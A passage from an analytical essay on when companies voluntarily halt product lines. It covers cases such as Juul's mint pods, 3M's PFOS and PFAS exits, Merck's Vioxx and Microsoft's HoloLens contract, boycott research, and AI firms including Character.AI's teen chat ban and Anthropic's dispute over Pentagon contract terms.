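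On 17 October 2019, Juul planned to keep selling its mint and menthol flavours. Matthew Myers, president of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, objected that 64 per cent of high-school vapers used one of these flavours (*Juul’s Decision to Keep Selling Mint/Menthol Flavors Shows Company Hasn’t Changed*, 2019). Three weeks later, Juul dropped mint. Researchers had just reported that more than 40 per cent of Juul users in two high-school year groups used mint more often than any other flavour (Kirkham, *Juul Labs to stop sales of mint-flavored nicotine pods in U.S*, 2019). Juul's chief executive, K.C. Crosthwaite, called the latest figures on teenage use "unacceptable" (Los Angeles Times, *Juul stops selling mint-flavored vape pods in U.S., keeps menthol*, 2019).

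Mint made up about 70 per cent of Juul's American sales, tobacco flavours 20 per cent and menthol 10 per cent, according to *Washington Post* figures summarised by KFF Health News. Juul was a private company and published no accounts that could confirm these figures. But even if mint's true share was half as large, Juul permanently gave up more of its current business than any other company in these cases.

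Juul's halt of mint pod sales still fails the two-year test. The Trump administration had announced in September 2019 that it intended to clear flavoured e-cigarettes from the market. In January 2020 the FDA said it would act against flavoured pods other than tobacco and menthol, and the policy took effect in February. Juul therefore gave up mint sales only three months before it would have lost them anyway. Those three months of sales were at most 17 or 18 per cent of a year's American revenue, and Juul lost less than that if some buyers switched to menthol. Myers said in the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Juul’s Decision to End Sales of Mint Pods Is Not a Substitute* (2019) that Juul wanted publicity for a step "it knows it will soon be required to take".

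Juul also had something to gain from dropping the flavour that teenagers liked most, because it would need the FDA's permission to stay on the market. Every e-cigarette maker had to apply, with applications due in 2020. The FDA authorised Juul's tobacco and menthol pods in 2025.

### 3M leaves PFOS, and later all of PFAS

3M had made PFOS, a chemical that repels oil and water, for about 40 years. It went into Scotchgard fabric protector, food packaging and firefighting foam. On 16 May 2000, 3M announced that it would phase out the chemistry behind these products, which accounted for about 2 per cent of its nearly $16 billion in annual sales (3M, 2000). It planned to finish most of the phase-out by the end of that year, but in the United States the process took until the end of 2002, according to 3M's *Form 10-K* for 2025.

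3M had found traces of PFOS in the general population's blood. In a 1998 study, most pups born to rats given regular doses died within four days. EPA officials told the *New York Times* that they had pressed 3M to act and would otherwise have taken steps to remove the product from the market. 3M insisted that its decision to halt was voluntary and that there was no danger to health. Some of its staff thought the concern was absurd. In an internal email, *The New York Times Article Today about the EPA's Version*, Sloan (2000) calculated that a man his size would have to eat half a pound of the packaging coating a day to match the rats' dose.

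Higgins (2003), in *3M and the Withdrawal of PFOS*, argues that the EPA almost certainly could not have carried out its threat. American law let the agency ban an existing chemical only if it could show an unreasonable risk, after weighing the product's benefits and the available substitutes. The EPA had spent nearly ten years and compiled a 45,000-page record to ban asbestos, and a court still struck down the ban. Its evidence on PFOS was much thinner, and an EPA official told Higgins that regulatory action would have been "difficult and time consuming at best". According to the EPA, it did issue rules on PFOS in March and December 2002, but these limited new uses of a chemical that 3M had already stopped making, so they made it harder to bring PFOS back but could not have forced 3M to stop.

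The 2000 decision therefore passes the two-year test more clearly than most. Higgins thinks 3M made it mainly because of its record of environmental responsibility, and that liability played a minor part. He relied partly on people at 3M and the EPA for accounts of their motives, so his explanation deserves less confidence than his legal analysis. He also shows that the company's image was at stake, because consumers would not have liked learning that 3M was fighting to keep a toxic chemical in their carpets and popcorn bags.

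Investors approved at first. edie reported that 3M's shares rose by $4.125 on the day of the announcement, although the company expected the phase-out to cost $200 million. Two days later, according to the article Sloan forwarded, the shares were only $1.125 above their starting price.

Scotchgard had sold about $300 million a year before the halt, and it lost two-thirds of those sales. 3M then relaunched it with a new formula and hoped to reach $500 million by 2008 (Floor Daily). The new formula used a shorter molecule from the same PFAS family. DuPont had been buying a related chemical, PFOA, from 3M to make Teflon, and it began making its own when 3M stopped.

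In December 2022, 3M decided to give up $1.3 billion of yearly PFAS sales, four times what it had given up in 2000. These sales made up 3.8 per cent of its 2022 revenue of $34.2 billion, and a smaller share of its profit because their margin was below the company's average. 3M (2023) also said that it would exclude the line's sales, income and exit costs from the adjusted results it presents to investors.

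3M attributed the decision to "accelerating regulatory trends" and the changing expectations of the public and its customers, while maintaining that PFAS could be made and used safely. Bloomberg Government's *3M to Stop Producing PFAS ‘Forever Chemicals’ by End of 2025* (2022) put more weight on lawsuits that could cost 3M billions of dollars in damages. The 2022 exit was less voluntary than the one in 2000. No law required 3M to stop making all PFAS by 2025, and Chemours, a DuPont spin-off, kept making them. But regulators were tightening limits in the United States and Europe, so 3M probably expected to lose some of these sales within a few years.

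3M met its 2025 deadline for ending PFAS manufacture. It had also promised to "work to discontinue" using PFAS in its own products by then, but *3M promised to phase out PFAS by the end of 2025* (2026), by the environmental group ChemSec, found that it had removed them from almost 7,000 products and still made some 14,000 that contained them. Most of the cleared products were abrasives and tapes, which ChemSec suspects were the easiest to change. ChemSec also found that 3M's sales of PFAS it had made itself more than doubled in 2025. Customers may have been stocking up before the deadline, but 3M declined to explain. The company says that it still buys parts such as batteries, circuit boards and seals that contain PFAS, and that some uses have no suitable alternative yet.

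### What the threat of a lawsuit does

Regulators played no direct part in Merck's withdrawal and had little power over 3M in 2000. Liability, the duty to pay people injured by a product, can push a company to stop where a regulator cannot. According to Higgins, a plaintiff in an American product case generally has to show that the product had a defect, that a safer and affordable design existed, and that the defect more likely than not caused the injury. The EPA had to meet a much higher standard to ban a chemical.

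A halt stops the exposure from growing, though it cannot undo past sales. It can also remove the worst evidence a jury might hear, that the company knew of the danger and kept selling. Higgins pointed out that PFOS would have built up in people and wildlife as long as production continued. Levels in 2000 were too low for plaintiffs to prove injury, but they might not have stayed that low.

In 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the American lawsuits over Vioxx. It had sold the drug for a little over five years, so each year of sales eventually cost about $0.9 billion in settlement, before legal fees, compared with about $1.2 billion in profit from the drug in 2003. If Merck had kept selling at half the volume, the same rates would have led to about $450 million in new claims for every $600 million in profit. A stronger warning would have weakened those claims, because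 patients would have known the risk, but juries might have punished a company that kept selling after its own trial had found the danger. On these figures Merck gave up little or nothing by stopping, although nobody knew in 2004 how large the settlement would be.

3M's costs are larger and came much later. Workers and neighbours of its Alabama plant sued in 2002 and 2004, and a Minnesota lawsuit followed (Minnesota Public Radio (2005)). In 2023 the company agreed to pay American water suppliers between $10.5 billion and $12.5 billion over 13 years. In November 2026 it committed another $7.35 billion over nine years to settle personal-injury claims, without admitting liability, according to Reuters' *3M commits US$7.35 billion to settle ‘forever chemicals’-related claims* (2026). About 115,000 to 120,000 people are eligible. Together the two settlements total at least $17.85 billion, more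 than 80 times the roughly $208 million that the product line earned before interest, tax and depreciation in 2022.

Much of that money is for firefighting foam, which 3M stopped making in its first exit. The company would have owed less if it had stopped in 1990, and probably much more if it had kept making PFOS until 2022. So the 2000 halt very likely saved 3M money, even though it gave up $320 million in yearly sales.

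It would have been hard to justify on those grounds at the time. At an 8 per cent discount rate, a bill of $18 billion due in 30 years is worth only about $1.8 billion today, and in 2000 3M had no reason to be sure it would ever have to pay. Liability is a much stronger deterrent when the harm appears quickly and a court can trace it, as with Vioxx, than when the harm is slow. It did not stop 3M from building a larger PFAS business after 2000.

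A halt also depends on someone finding the harm. Heart attacks are common among people old enough to have arthritis, so a Vioxx patient who had one could hardly have proved that the drug caused it without a large controlled trial. Merck ran that trial itself. A company that worries mainly about lawsuits has a reason not to look too closely for harm.

### Forced in all but name

A defender of the strong claim can accept all these figures and still argue that none of the companies halted voluntarily. On this view, Juul acted slightly before a regulator would have forced it to, Merck followed its lawyers' advice, and Ethyl and 3M gave in to public officials who could have made it harder for them to do business.

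The reply is right about Juul. The line it halted was huge but was about to become illegal to sell, and the FDA later banned almost exactly the products Juul had stopped selling.

The argument that the company was forced to stop is less convincing for Merck. Managers nearly always stop because continuing would lose them customers or staff, or expose them to damages. If every such loss counts as force, no halt can count as voluntary, and the argument can't be tested. A fairer check is whether another company in a similar position carried on. Pfizer kept selling Celebrex, so it was possible to go on selling this type of drug despite safety concerns, even if the evidence against Merck's drug was worse. Chemours carried on with PFAS. By contrast, no big company could openly go on selling mint pods after February 2020.

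Merck is therefore the best counterexample to the strong claim. It gave up a product that was large in both revenue and profit, when no law required it to and the regulator might well have let sales continue. But a clean refutation needs a company that could have kept most of the business, and Merck could probably have kept half at best. The trial results had wiped out much of the drug's value before the managers met. The decision cost Merck only the remaining value, and after subtracting the lawsuits it avoided, the net loss may have been small.

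3M's two exits can't refute the claim, because both product lines made up a small share of the company's revenue and profit. They are more useful as evidence of what besides a product's size can lead a company to halt it.

Ethyl is unusual because its owners shut the business down for about a year, even though it was expected to grow enormously and most of its market was still open to them. If expected growth counts, this goes further than the strong claim allows. But they were only postponing the profits, and they could afford to wait. Nobody knows whether they would have stayed out for good if the committee had reported that leaded petrol was dangerous, since no federal agency could have forced them to.

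## Whether small size explains the halts

DuPont, Google, Amazon and 3M gave up lines that brought in less than 4 per cent of their sales. Juul gave up most of its American business, but a federal ban was three months away. A sceptic can build an argument on this pattern:

1. The halts on record involved small lines.
2. When a company halted a large line, someone was compelling it to.
3. Therefore the size of a line decides whether a company will halt it.

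Both premises are roughly true, with Merck's withdrawal of Vioxx as the main exception. But they do not establish the conclusion, because they cover only the lines that companies gave up and leave out the lines they kept.

### Most product lines are small

A company with 50 product lines of equal size gets 2 per cent of its sales from each. If its managers drew lots to choose a line to halt, they would give up 2 per cent of sales whichever line they picked. An observer who saw only the halts might conclude that the company was protecting larger lines, even though all its lines are the same size.

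Companies often have one or two main lines and many minor ones. Suppose one line brings in half of a company's sales and 25 others bring in 2 per cent each. If the company chose which line to halt at random, it would pick a small one 25 times out of 26, and five halts in a row would all involve small lines 82 per cent of the time. If size decided everything, all five would always be small. Five small halts are almost as likely under one theory as the other, so they give little reason to prefer either.

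The calculation depends on how unevenly a company's output is spread across its products. Bernard, Redding and Schott (2010), in *Multiple-product firms and product switching*, measured this with the US manufacturing census, which sorts output into about 1,500 categories such as passenger cars or copper wire. In firms that made ten products, the largest accounted for 46 per cent of output on average, the second for 20 and the third for 12. Six of the ten each accounted for 5 per cent or less. Choosing products at random in such a firm would produce five small halts in a row about one time in 13, so the sceptic's record would be some evidence there. But DuPont, Google and Amazon each sold far more than ten products. The census categories are also broad, and Juul's mint and menthol pods would probably have counted as one product.

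There is also no natural way to decide what counts as one line. Project Maven was one of many contracts at Google. Police forces were one group of customers for Rekognition, which was one of many services at AWS. Observers usually treat whatever a company stopped as the line, so a partial halt will nearly always look small. The halts with the largest revenue shares were at Ethyl, which sold a single product, and Juul, which sold a handful of flavours. A halted line's share of revenue may reflect how many things a company sells as much as its willingness to stop selling one.

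### What manufacturers drop in ordinary business

Companies routinely discontinue products without any protest. Bernard and colleagues compared what surviving American manufacturers made in 1987, 1992 and 1997. Over an average five-year interval, 40 per cent of firms dropped at least one product, including 25 per cent that also added products. Some halts that follow a campaign will be ordinary discontinuations presented more favourably, as IBM's exit from facial recognition seems to have been.

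Bernard and colleagues examined about 80,000 pairings of a firm with a product in 1992 and checked which had ended by 1997. They compared each firm's sales of a product, and how long it had made the product, with the averages for other firms making it. They also allowed for traits of the firm and the product, such as an industry-wide fall in demand. They estimated that doubling a product's relative size lowered the chance that the firm would drop it by about 5 percentage points, while doubling its relative age lowered the chance by about 15 points.

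This supports the weaker version of the sceptic's claim, that companies drop small product lines more readily. Relative size differs slightly from revenue share, since a product can bring in much of a small firm's revenue and still be small compared with rival products. The finding also supports the earlier suspicion that small products are overrepresented in lists of halts because firms drop them anyway.

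The same census data are evidence against the premise that companies give up large lines only under compulsion. Products that firms were about to drop made up 29 per cent of the average firm's output in 1987 and 26 per cent in 1992. Since only about 40 per cent of firms dropped anything, the dropped products must have averaged around two-thirds of output at the firms that did. This average gives every firm equal weight regardless of size, and many small firms made only one product, so replacing it meant dropping everything. Even so, firms often drop large lines in ordinary business without a regulator ordering it.

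Five in eight firms that dropped a product also added one in the same period, and many of them presumably had something better to make. A manager who would never close a main product line without a replacement may close it willingly when a more profitable one is ready. The census figures record only what each firm produced, so they cannot show how often an outside objection was the deciding factor.

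### Small lines that companies kept

Small size alone does not make a company under pressure give up a product quickly. DuPont refused a request from three senators twenty days before it gave up CFCs, and Amazon sold facial recognition to the police through two years of protest, though both lines were small throughout.

Microsoft kept a small product line despite protests and never reversed that decision. In November 2018 the US Army gave the company a contract worth up to $479 million to adapt its HoloLens headset for soldiers. HoloLens projects images over the wearer's view. The Army wanted it for training and for combat, where it would show troops maps, night vision and where their weapons were aimed. One stated purpose was to increase soldiers' "lethality".

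Microsoft had already announced its position in October 2018, a few weeks after Google withdrew from bidding for the Pentagon's JEDI cloud contract. Brad Smith wrote that Microsoft would go on selling technology to the American military and that employees who objected could ask to move to other work. This gave dissenters an alternative to resigning, and it made clear that employees who petitioned against the sales would be asking the company to break a public commitment.

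Even so, in February 2019 a group of employees petitioned Smith and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, saying they had not signed up to develop weapons. They wanted Microsoft to cancel the headset contract, stop all work on weapons technology and appoint an outside ethics board with the power to enforce the policy. Microsoft kept the contract, and three days after the petition Nadella told CNN that the company had made a principled decision not to withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect their freedom.

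The whole $479 million equalled 0.4 per cent of Microsoft's revenue of $126 billion in the year to June 2019, and the Army was spreading the money over more than one year. The headset line was therefore peripheral by current sales, though arguably not by expected growth. In March 2021 the Army agreed to buy up to 120,000 headsets in a deal worth as much as $21.9 billion over ten years. At about $2.2 billion a year, the deal would have been 1.3 per cent of Microsoft's revenue, roughly seven times the share that Maven's hoped-for $250 million would have had at Google.

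Expected growth and the strength of the protest may both have contributed to the different outcomes. At most a few hundred people signed the Microsoft letter. Even 300 would have been about 0.2 per cent of the workforce, compared with the 4 per cent of Google's staff who signed the letter about Maven. Microsoft was also competing for JEDI, which it won that October. Because the two companies differed in several ways, this one comparison can't show which difference mattered most.

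The headset failed for other reasons. Soldiers who tested it in 2022 complained of headaches, eyestrain and nausea, and Congress then refused most of the money the Army had requested for more headsets. In February 2025 Microsoft agreed to hand development and production to Anduril, a defence start-up, and to stay on as a cloud computing supplier. This was an ordinary commercial retreat, but if a protest had been under way at the time, it might now appear in lists of corporate restraint.

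### When companies give in to campaigners

Unlike most case histories, statistical studies include companies that refused to concede as well as those that conceded. King (2008), in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, analysed boycotts of American companies that major national newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. About a quarter of the companies conceded, according to *Brayden King*, a Scholars Strategy Network summary of his research. Companies were more likely to concede when the boycott received heavy press coverage, and coverage had a larger effect on companies whose reputations had recently fallen.

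King (2011), in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*, then asked how boycotts do damage. He distinguished "market disruption", measured by the fall in the company's share price, from "mediated disruption", measured by the amount of national press coverage. He studied 133 boycotts of 177 firms, according to Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011). Share prices fell by an average of half a per cent after the announcement and by about 0.7 per cent for each day of national coverage.

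Those percentages apply to the value of the whole company, not just the disputed product. For a company worth $45 billion, 0.7 per cent is $315 million. If the falls were permanent, six days of coverage would cost shareholders $1.89 billion, more than the $1.68 billion net cost of losing the invented high-margin line described earlier. This probably overstates the effect of coverage, because prices may recover and newspapers may cover a boycott more when the company is already in trouble, but it shows how a campaign can cost shareholders more than giving up a product line's profit.

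Unexpectedly, larger firms in these results were more vulnerable to both kinds of disruption, while spare financial resources protected a firm's share price. Admired companies suffered less at first but later drew 4.4 times as much coverage as companies not in *Fortune* magazine's ranking of reputations. King advised admired companies to concede early. Google in 2018 fits that description well.

But boycotts often demand much less than a halt. Religious complaints were the most common kind in King's data, at 23 per cent, while environmental and consumer-product complaints together made up 20 per cent. One of the concessions came from Toyota, which in 2001 withdrew an advertisement that Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition had called racist and promised to spend more with minority businesses. Pulling an advertisement costs far less than leaving a market, so the share of companies that would halt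 a product under a boycott is probably well below a quarter. The sample also leaves out campaigns too small to reach the newspapers, and those presumably succeed less often.

Campaigners do not always use boycotts. Eesley and Lenox (2006), in *Firm responses to secondary stakeholder action*, compiled a dataset of more than 600 actions by outside groups, such as environmental organisations, that have no contract with the company. They theorise that a company's response depends on the particular combination of group, request and firm, specifically how powerful the group is, how legitimate the request seems and how urgent it is. Boston College Center for Corporate Citizenship's *What drives firm response to stakeholders?* (2014) reports that companies are influenced by how other companies respond, and that they have responded more to groups with greater financial assets and to requests that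 the public regards as legitimate. The Rockefeller Foundation had both advantages when it intervened at Monsanto, since it was rich and plainly not hostile to crop science.

Activists' choice of targets complicates all these findings. Lenox and Eesley (2009), in *Private Environmental Activism and the Selection and Response of Firm Targets*, modeled together which firms activists target and how those firms respond, and tested the model on environmental campaigns against American firms between 1988 and 2003. If activists prefer targets that are likely to yield, targets will concede more often than companies in general would. And if activists expect small lines to be easier, they will aim at those, which adds more small halts to the record.

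Eesley, Decelles and Lenox (2021), in *Through the Mud or in the Boardroom*, found that traditional activist groups relied on protests and boycotts, which were associated with greater media attention. Religious groups and activist investors relied more on lawsuits and shareholder votes, which were associated with investors seeing the company as riskier. Publicity may be becoming less effective. According to the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research, King has suggested that companies might now do better to "wait it out", because so many of them face campaigns that the public cannot follow every campaign.

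The main influences in this research are publicity, reputation, wealth and legitimacy, not the share of revenue that came from whatever campaigners wanted stopped. A researcher could test the sceptic's claim directly by adding that share to each entry in a data set like King's, for both the companies that refused and those that gave in.

Case studies of protest against particular technologies, such as nuclear power, genetically modified crops and geoengineering experiments, cannot answer this question. They mostly concern governments rather than companies, and it is easy to misjudge what a protest contributed. A protest's contribution is the chance of the outcome with the protest minus the chance without it. Suppose a company had a 60 per cent chance of dropping an unprofitable product and a campaign raised that to 75 per cent. The campaign added 15 percentage points, but once the product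 is gone, the campaign will seem entirely responsible. Hindsight can also cause the opposite error, because a technology that protesters stopped early may look as though it was always going to fail. A handful of case studies cannot show which error is larger.

### Heading off a law

Companies also restrain themselves to prevent government regulation. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998; journal version 2000) models this as a three-stage game. First, companies choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Next, consumers see the cuts and decide whether to organise and lobby for a law. If they do, both sides spend money on influence, and the result is a legal requirement on top of the voluntary cut. Finally, the companies produce and sell their goods.

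Lobbying is expensive for both consumers and companies, so both can gain from a bargain that nobody has to negotiate. Suppose a law would be worth $100 million to consumers, who would have to spend $30 million on organising and $20 million on lobbying to get it. They would gain $50 million overall, so they would fight for it. The law would cost the companies $80 million and resisting it another $15 million, for a total of $95 million.

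Now suppose the companies first make a cut that is worth $70 million to consumers and costs $56 million. Consumers could still fight for a law that might raise their total benefit to $110 million, but the extra $40 million would cost them $30 million for organising and perhaps $15 million for lobbying, so they don't try. They end up with $70 million instead of $50 million, and the companies lose $56 million instead of $95 million. Maxwell and colleagues show that, under certain conditions on how lobbying works, both sides are always better off when companies head off a law.

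Whether the theory predicts restraint depends mainly on how much it costs opponents to organise. If organising cost more than $80 million, consumers would never fight, and the companies would have no reason to cut anything. If it cost nothing, the companies might have to cut as much as the law would require, or more, because consumers could demand a further cut after each voluntary one. Fighting the law could then be cheaper than cutting voluntarily. Restraint is therefore most likely when a law is a real threat but not a certainty, and companies will offer only enough to keep their opponents from organising. A complete halt should be rare, since a partial one is usually enough.

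The incentive is weaker when rival companies cannot coordinate, because each prefers to let the others cut back and share the protection without cutting back itself. Maxwell and colleagues find that such companies can still head off a law, but only if consumers' costs of organising are higher than they would need to be if the companies acted together. They conclude that competition law should let rivals agree on voluntary environmental restraint.

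To test the theory, Maxwell and colleagues examined 17 toxic chemicals that American factories were free to release. Total releases fell by 40 per cent between 1987 and 1992. They used membership of the environmental groups Sierra Club and Natural Resources Defense Council to measure how easily people in each state could organise. Because pollution might itself affect membership, they predicted membership from factors such as education and voting. States with higher predicted membership had lower releases per dollar of factory output. This fits the theory, but well-educated states may attract cleaner factories for unrelated reasons. The companies were also reducing a by-product, which is easier than giving up something they sell.

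The theory that companies halt a product to head off a law fits only some of the halts. SC Johnson left CFC aerosols in 1975, but a ban followed in 1978 because one company's restraint could not protect an industry. Juul dropped mint when federal restrictions were almost certain, so it could hope to gain regulators' goodwill but not to avoid the restrictions. Google faced no threat of a law over Maven. DuPont wanted the ozone treaty because the treaty bound DuPont's rivals and created a market for substitutes, which is close to the opposite of heading off a law. 3M's 2000 exit is harder for the theory to explain, because the EPA would have struggled to carry out its threat and 3M stopped anyway.

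Amazon's moratorium fits the theory better. It came while a police reform bill was before Congress, was initially limited to a year, and covered only part of what the bill's supporters feared. But Amazon also asked Congress to legislate, which fits the theory only if the company wanted a mild law instead of a strict one.

The model assumes that the voluntary cut is binding, for example because the company has built it into its factories or irrevocably tied its brand to it. Otherwise the company could wait until its opponents had disbanded and then resume. DuPont's plans to close plants came closer to being binding than Google's published principles, which the company could easily rewrite.

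### The halts side by side

The table covers thirteen halts. "Rivals bound" means that something prevented competitors from taking over the sales.

| Halt | Revenue share | Expected growth | Substitute | Pending law | Outside pressure | Rivals bound | Lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethyl, leaded petrol, 1925 | 100% | Very high | No | Local bans | Press, Surgeon General | Yes, by patent | No, about a year |
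| SC Johnson, CFC sprays, 1975 | Not published | Little lost | Yes | Possible | Scientists' warnings | Not until 1978 | Yes, law from 1978 |
| DuPont, CFCs, 1988 | 2% | Capped by treaty | In development | Treaty, likely to tighten | Scientists, senators | Yes, by treaty | Yes, law from 1996 |
| Monsanto, sterile seed, 1999 | 0 | Uncertain | Patents and contracts | Bans in some countries | Campaigners, Rockefeller | Partly | Yes |
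| 3M, PFOS, 2000 | 2% | Not published | Related chemical | Weak threat | EPA | No | Yes |
| Monsanto, wheat, 2004 | 0 | Shrinking | Other modified crops | None | Farmers, foreign buyers | No | Yes |
| Merck, Vioxx, 2004 | 11% | Falling | Little | None | Risk of lawsuits | No | Yes |
| Google, Maven, 2018 | 0.01% | Small for Google | No | None | Staff | No | No, under seven years |
| Juul, mint pods, 2019 | About 70% of US sales | Near zero after ban | Menthol pods | Near certain | Campaigners, regulators | Yes, within three months | Yes, law from 2020 |
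| IBM, facial recognition, 2020 | Little or none | Low | No | Bill, never passed | Protests | No | No, three years |
| Amazon, police face searches, 2020 | Not published, tiny | Some | No | Bill, never passed | Protests, staff | No | Yes, but narrower |
| Microsoft, police sales, 2020 | 0 | Some | No | Bill, never passed | Protests | No | Yes |
| 3M, all PFAS manufacture, 2022 | 3.8% | Shrinking | Unclear | Tightening limits | Lawsuits, customers | No | Yes, so far |

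Revenue share does not distinguish the halts that lasted from the three that companies reversed. Ethyl resumed a line that was its whole business, while Google and IBM resumed lines that brought in almost none of their revenue. In the halts that lasted, the line's share of revenue ranged from zero to about 70 per cent. Outside pressure does not distinguish the two groups either, because every company faced some.

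A pending law is useful to a company only if it passes. SC Johnson, DuPont and Juul could not have returned once the law had changed, so their halts show the effect of the law, not whether the companies would have stayed out by choice. In the other ten cases, whether rivals were free to sell does little to explain which companies reversed. Google and IBM reversed while their competitors were free to sell, but Amazon, Microsoft, Merck and 3M have stayed out under the same condition.

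Having a substitute fits the outcomes better than size does. None of the three companies that reversed had one, while six of the ten lasting halts involved a substitute of some kind. A company with something else to sell to the same customers has less reason to return. But if reversals fell on the thirteen halts at random, all three would land among the seven without a clear substitute about one time in eight. Without the three halts that the law made permanent, the figure is 29 per cent. The pattern justifies looking further but is too weak to count as a finding, especially since, with several columns to search, one was likely to line up with the outcome anyway.

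The halts that lasted without a substitute suggest another possible explanation, that something besides the original pressure discouraged a return. Merck and 3M faced lawsuits over past sales, and Microsoft had put its promise into its contract terms. By contrast, Ethyl's critics lost their main argument when the committee reported, and Google's staff lost much of their power. This explanation fits partly because it was drawn from these cases, so it needs testing on other halts.

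The thirteen cases are also not all independent. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft decided within four days of one another, in response to the same events, and Monsanto and 3M each appear twice. All thirteen were well known enough to leave a record, so quiet halts and refusals are missing. Including them might change any of these counts.

Finally, "lasted" means only that a company has not yet reversed the halt. Google's weapons pledge would have counted as lasting until the company dropped it in February 2025, after six years and eight months. The police halts at Amazon and Microsoft are now six and a half years old.

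## AI companies: side products, held-back releases and the main line

No company in the table's thirteen halts held back a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI systems of its day. Since late 2025, AI developers have closed a product to some users, refused a customer's terms and delayed a release. Stopping work on better models would cost them far more, and in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop that work if its safeguards fell behind.

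### Character.AI and its teenage users

Character.AI, an American start-up, lets people talk to chatbots that play characters, from video-game heroes to imitations of celebrities. On 29 October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025). Until then it limited them to two hours of chat a day and planned to lower the limit in steps. It offered them tools for making videos, stories and streams with the same characters instead, according to Windows Report's *Character.AI to End Open-Ended Chats for Teen Users by November 25*.

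Character.AI had about 20 million monthly users and said that fewer than one in ten had given an age under 18. The true share was probably higher, since children who want to avoid restrictions have a reason to claim to be adults. The company has not published what teenagers spent, but their share of revenue was probably below their share of users because they are less likely than adults to have a bank card.

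The cost also depended on how well the company could tell who was under 18. Weak age checks would make the halt cheaper but less effective, because teenagers who passed as adults would remain users. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported doubts about the planned checks, although child-safety advocates praised the decision.

Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots*, reported that several lawsuits had accused the company of endangering children. Families had filed a growing number of them over the previous year. The day before the announcement, two US senators had introduced a bill to bar AI companions for minors, but a ban was less certain than the one Juul faced when it dropped mint pods. Character.AI's position was closer to Merck's, because each further month of teenage chat could have led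 to new claims, and more damaging ones now that the company knew of the alleged harm. Giving up less than a tenth of its users to limit that risk may well have left the start-up better off.

### The Pentagon's terms

Anthropic signed its Pentagon contract, worth up to $200 million, in July 2025. It ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to accept the new wording. Anthropic refused on 26 February, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), which follows the later court opinion.

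Amodei, quoted in Reason's *AI Companies Learn the Word No*, argued that AI could turn data already on sale into a complete picture of anybody's life, and that current systems were too unreliable to select and attack targets without a human. Anthropic refused these two uses but wanted to keep all its other military work, whereas Google had left Maven altogether.

The Pentagon contract was small relative to Anthropic's sales. Particle News put the company's annualised revenue (current sales scaled up to a full year) at roughly $14 billion in February and $47 billion by early June. Even if the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million in a single year, that would have been 1.4 per cent of sales at the February rate and 0.4 per cent at the June rate.

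The threatened losses were much larger. Hegseth wrote on social media that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do commercial business with Anthropic, and President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, according to Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026). Anthropic relies on Amazon and Google for computing capacity, and both are military contractors. If the government had enforced Hegseth's statement literally, Anthropic might have been unable to run its models for anyone. A one in fifty chance of losing a year's sales at the February rate would have meant an expected loss of $280 million, more than the value of the whole contract.

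The formal label, which Hegseth issued on 3 March, was much narrower. It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a category the government had previously used only for foreign adversaries. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, told customers that the label covered Claude only where they used it as a direct part of a contract with the department. On 6 March, the department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-June the department had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other suppliers.

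Anthropic executives said the label could cost the company billions of dollars in lost business and damage to its reputation, according to CGTN (2026). Two billion dollars would be ten times the contract's value. The executives had a reason to estimate high, since Anthropic was asking courts to suspend the label and had to show serious harm. But the appeals court in Washington agreed that some irreparable harm was likely, even though it refused the request (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026).

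Some of the effects were favourable. On 28 February Claude overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, according to Lightsource. Accepting the terms also had drawbacks. When OpenAI signed a similar deal, customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. Nolan reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic". Anthropic's revenue more than tripled in the months after the label, though it might have risen faster without it.

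The case is still in the courts. Anthropic had to sue in two places because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. A federal court in California blocked one designation in March, and in late August the judge ruled that it was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one on 25 September, so the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), writing on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court probably would, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

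The majority's reasoning would make refusals riskier for any AI supplier. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design so that it would not perform tasks the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). An AI developer can update a model after selling it, so a customer may read the developer's objection to one use as a threat to all the others. Refrigerator makers that bought Freon from DuPont did not have to worry that DuPont would change the gas already in their machines.

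The Pentagon had threatened the label before Anthropic refused, so the company knew it was risking more than the contract. It was legally free to continue under the new terms, as OpenAI, xAI and later Google did. The dispute therefore passes the two-year test, and it is the best case so far of a company accepting a net cost that may have been many times the value of what it gave up. Because the business line was peripheral, the dispute does not refute the strong form of the sceptic's claim. It does show that revenue share can understate the cost by a factor of ten or more when the customer can retaliate.

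### Holding back Mythos

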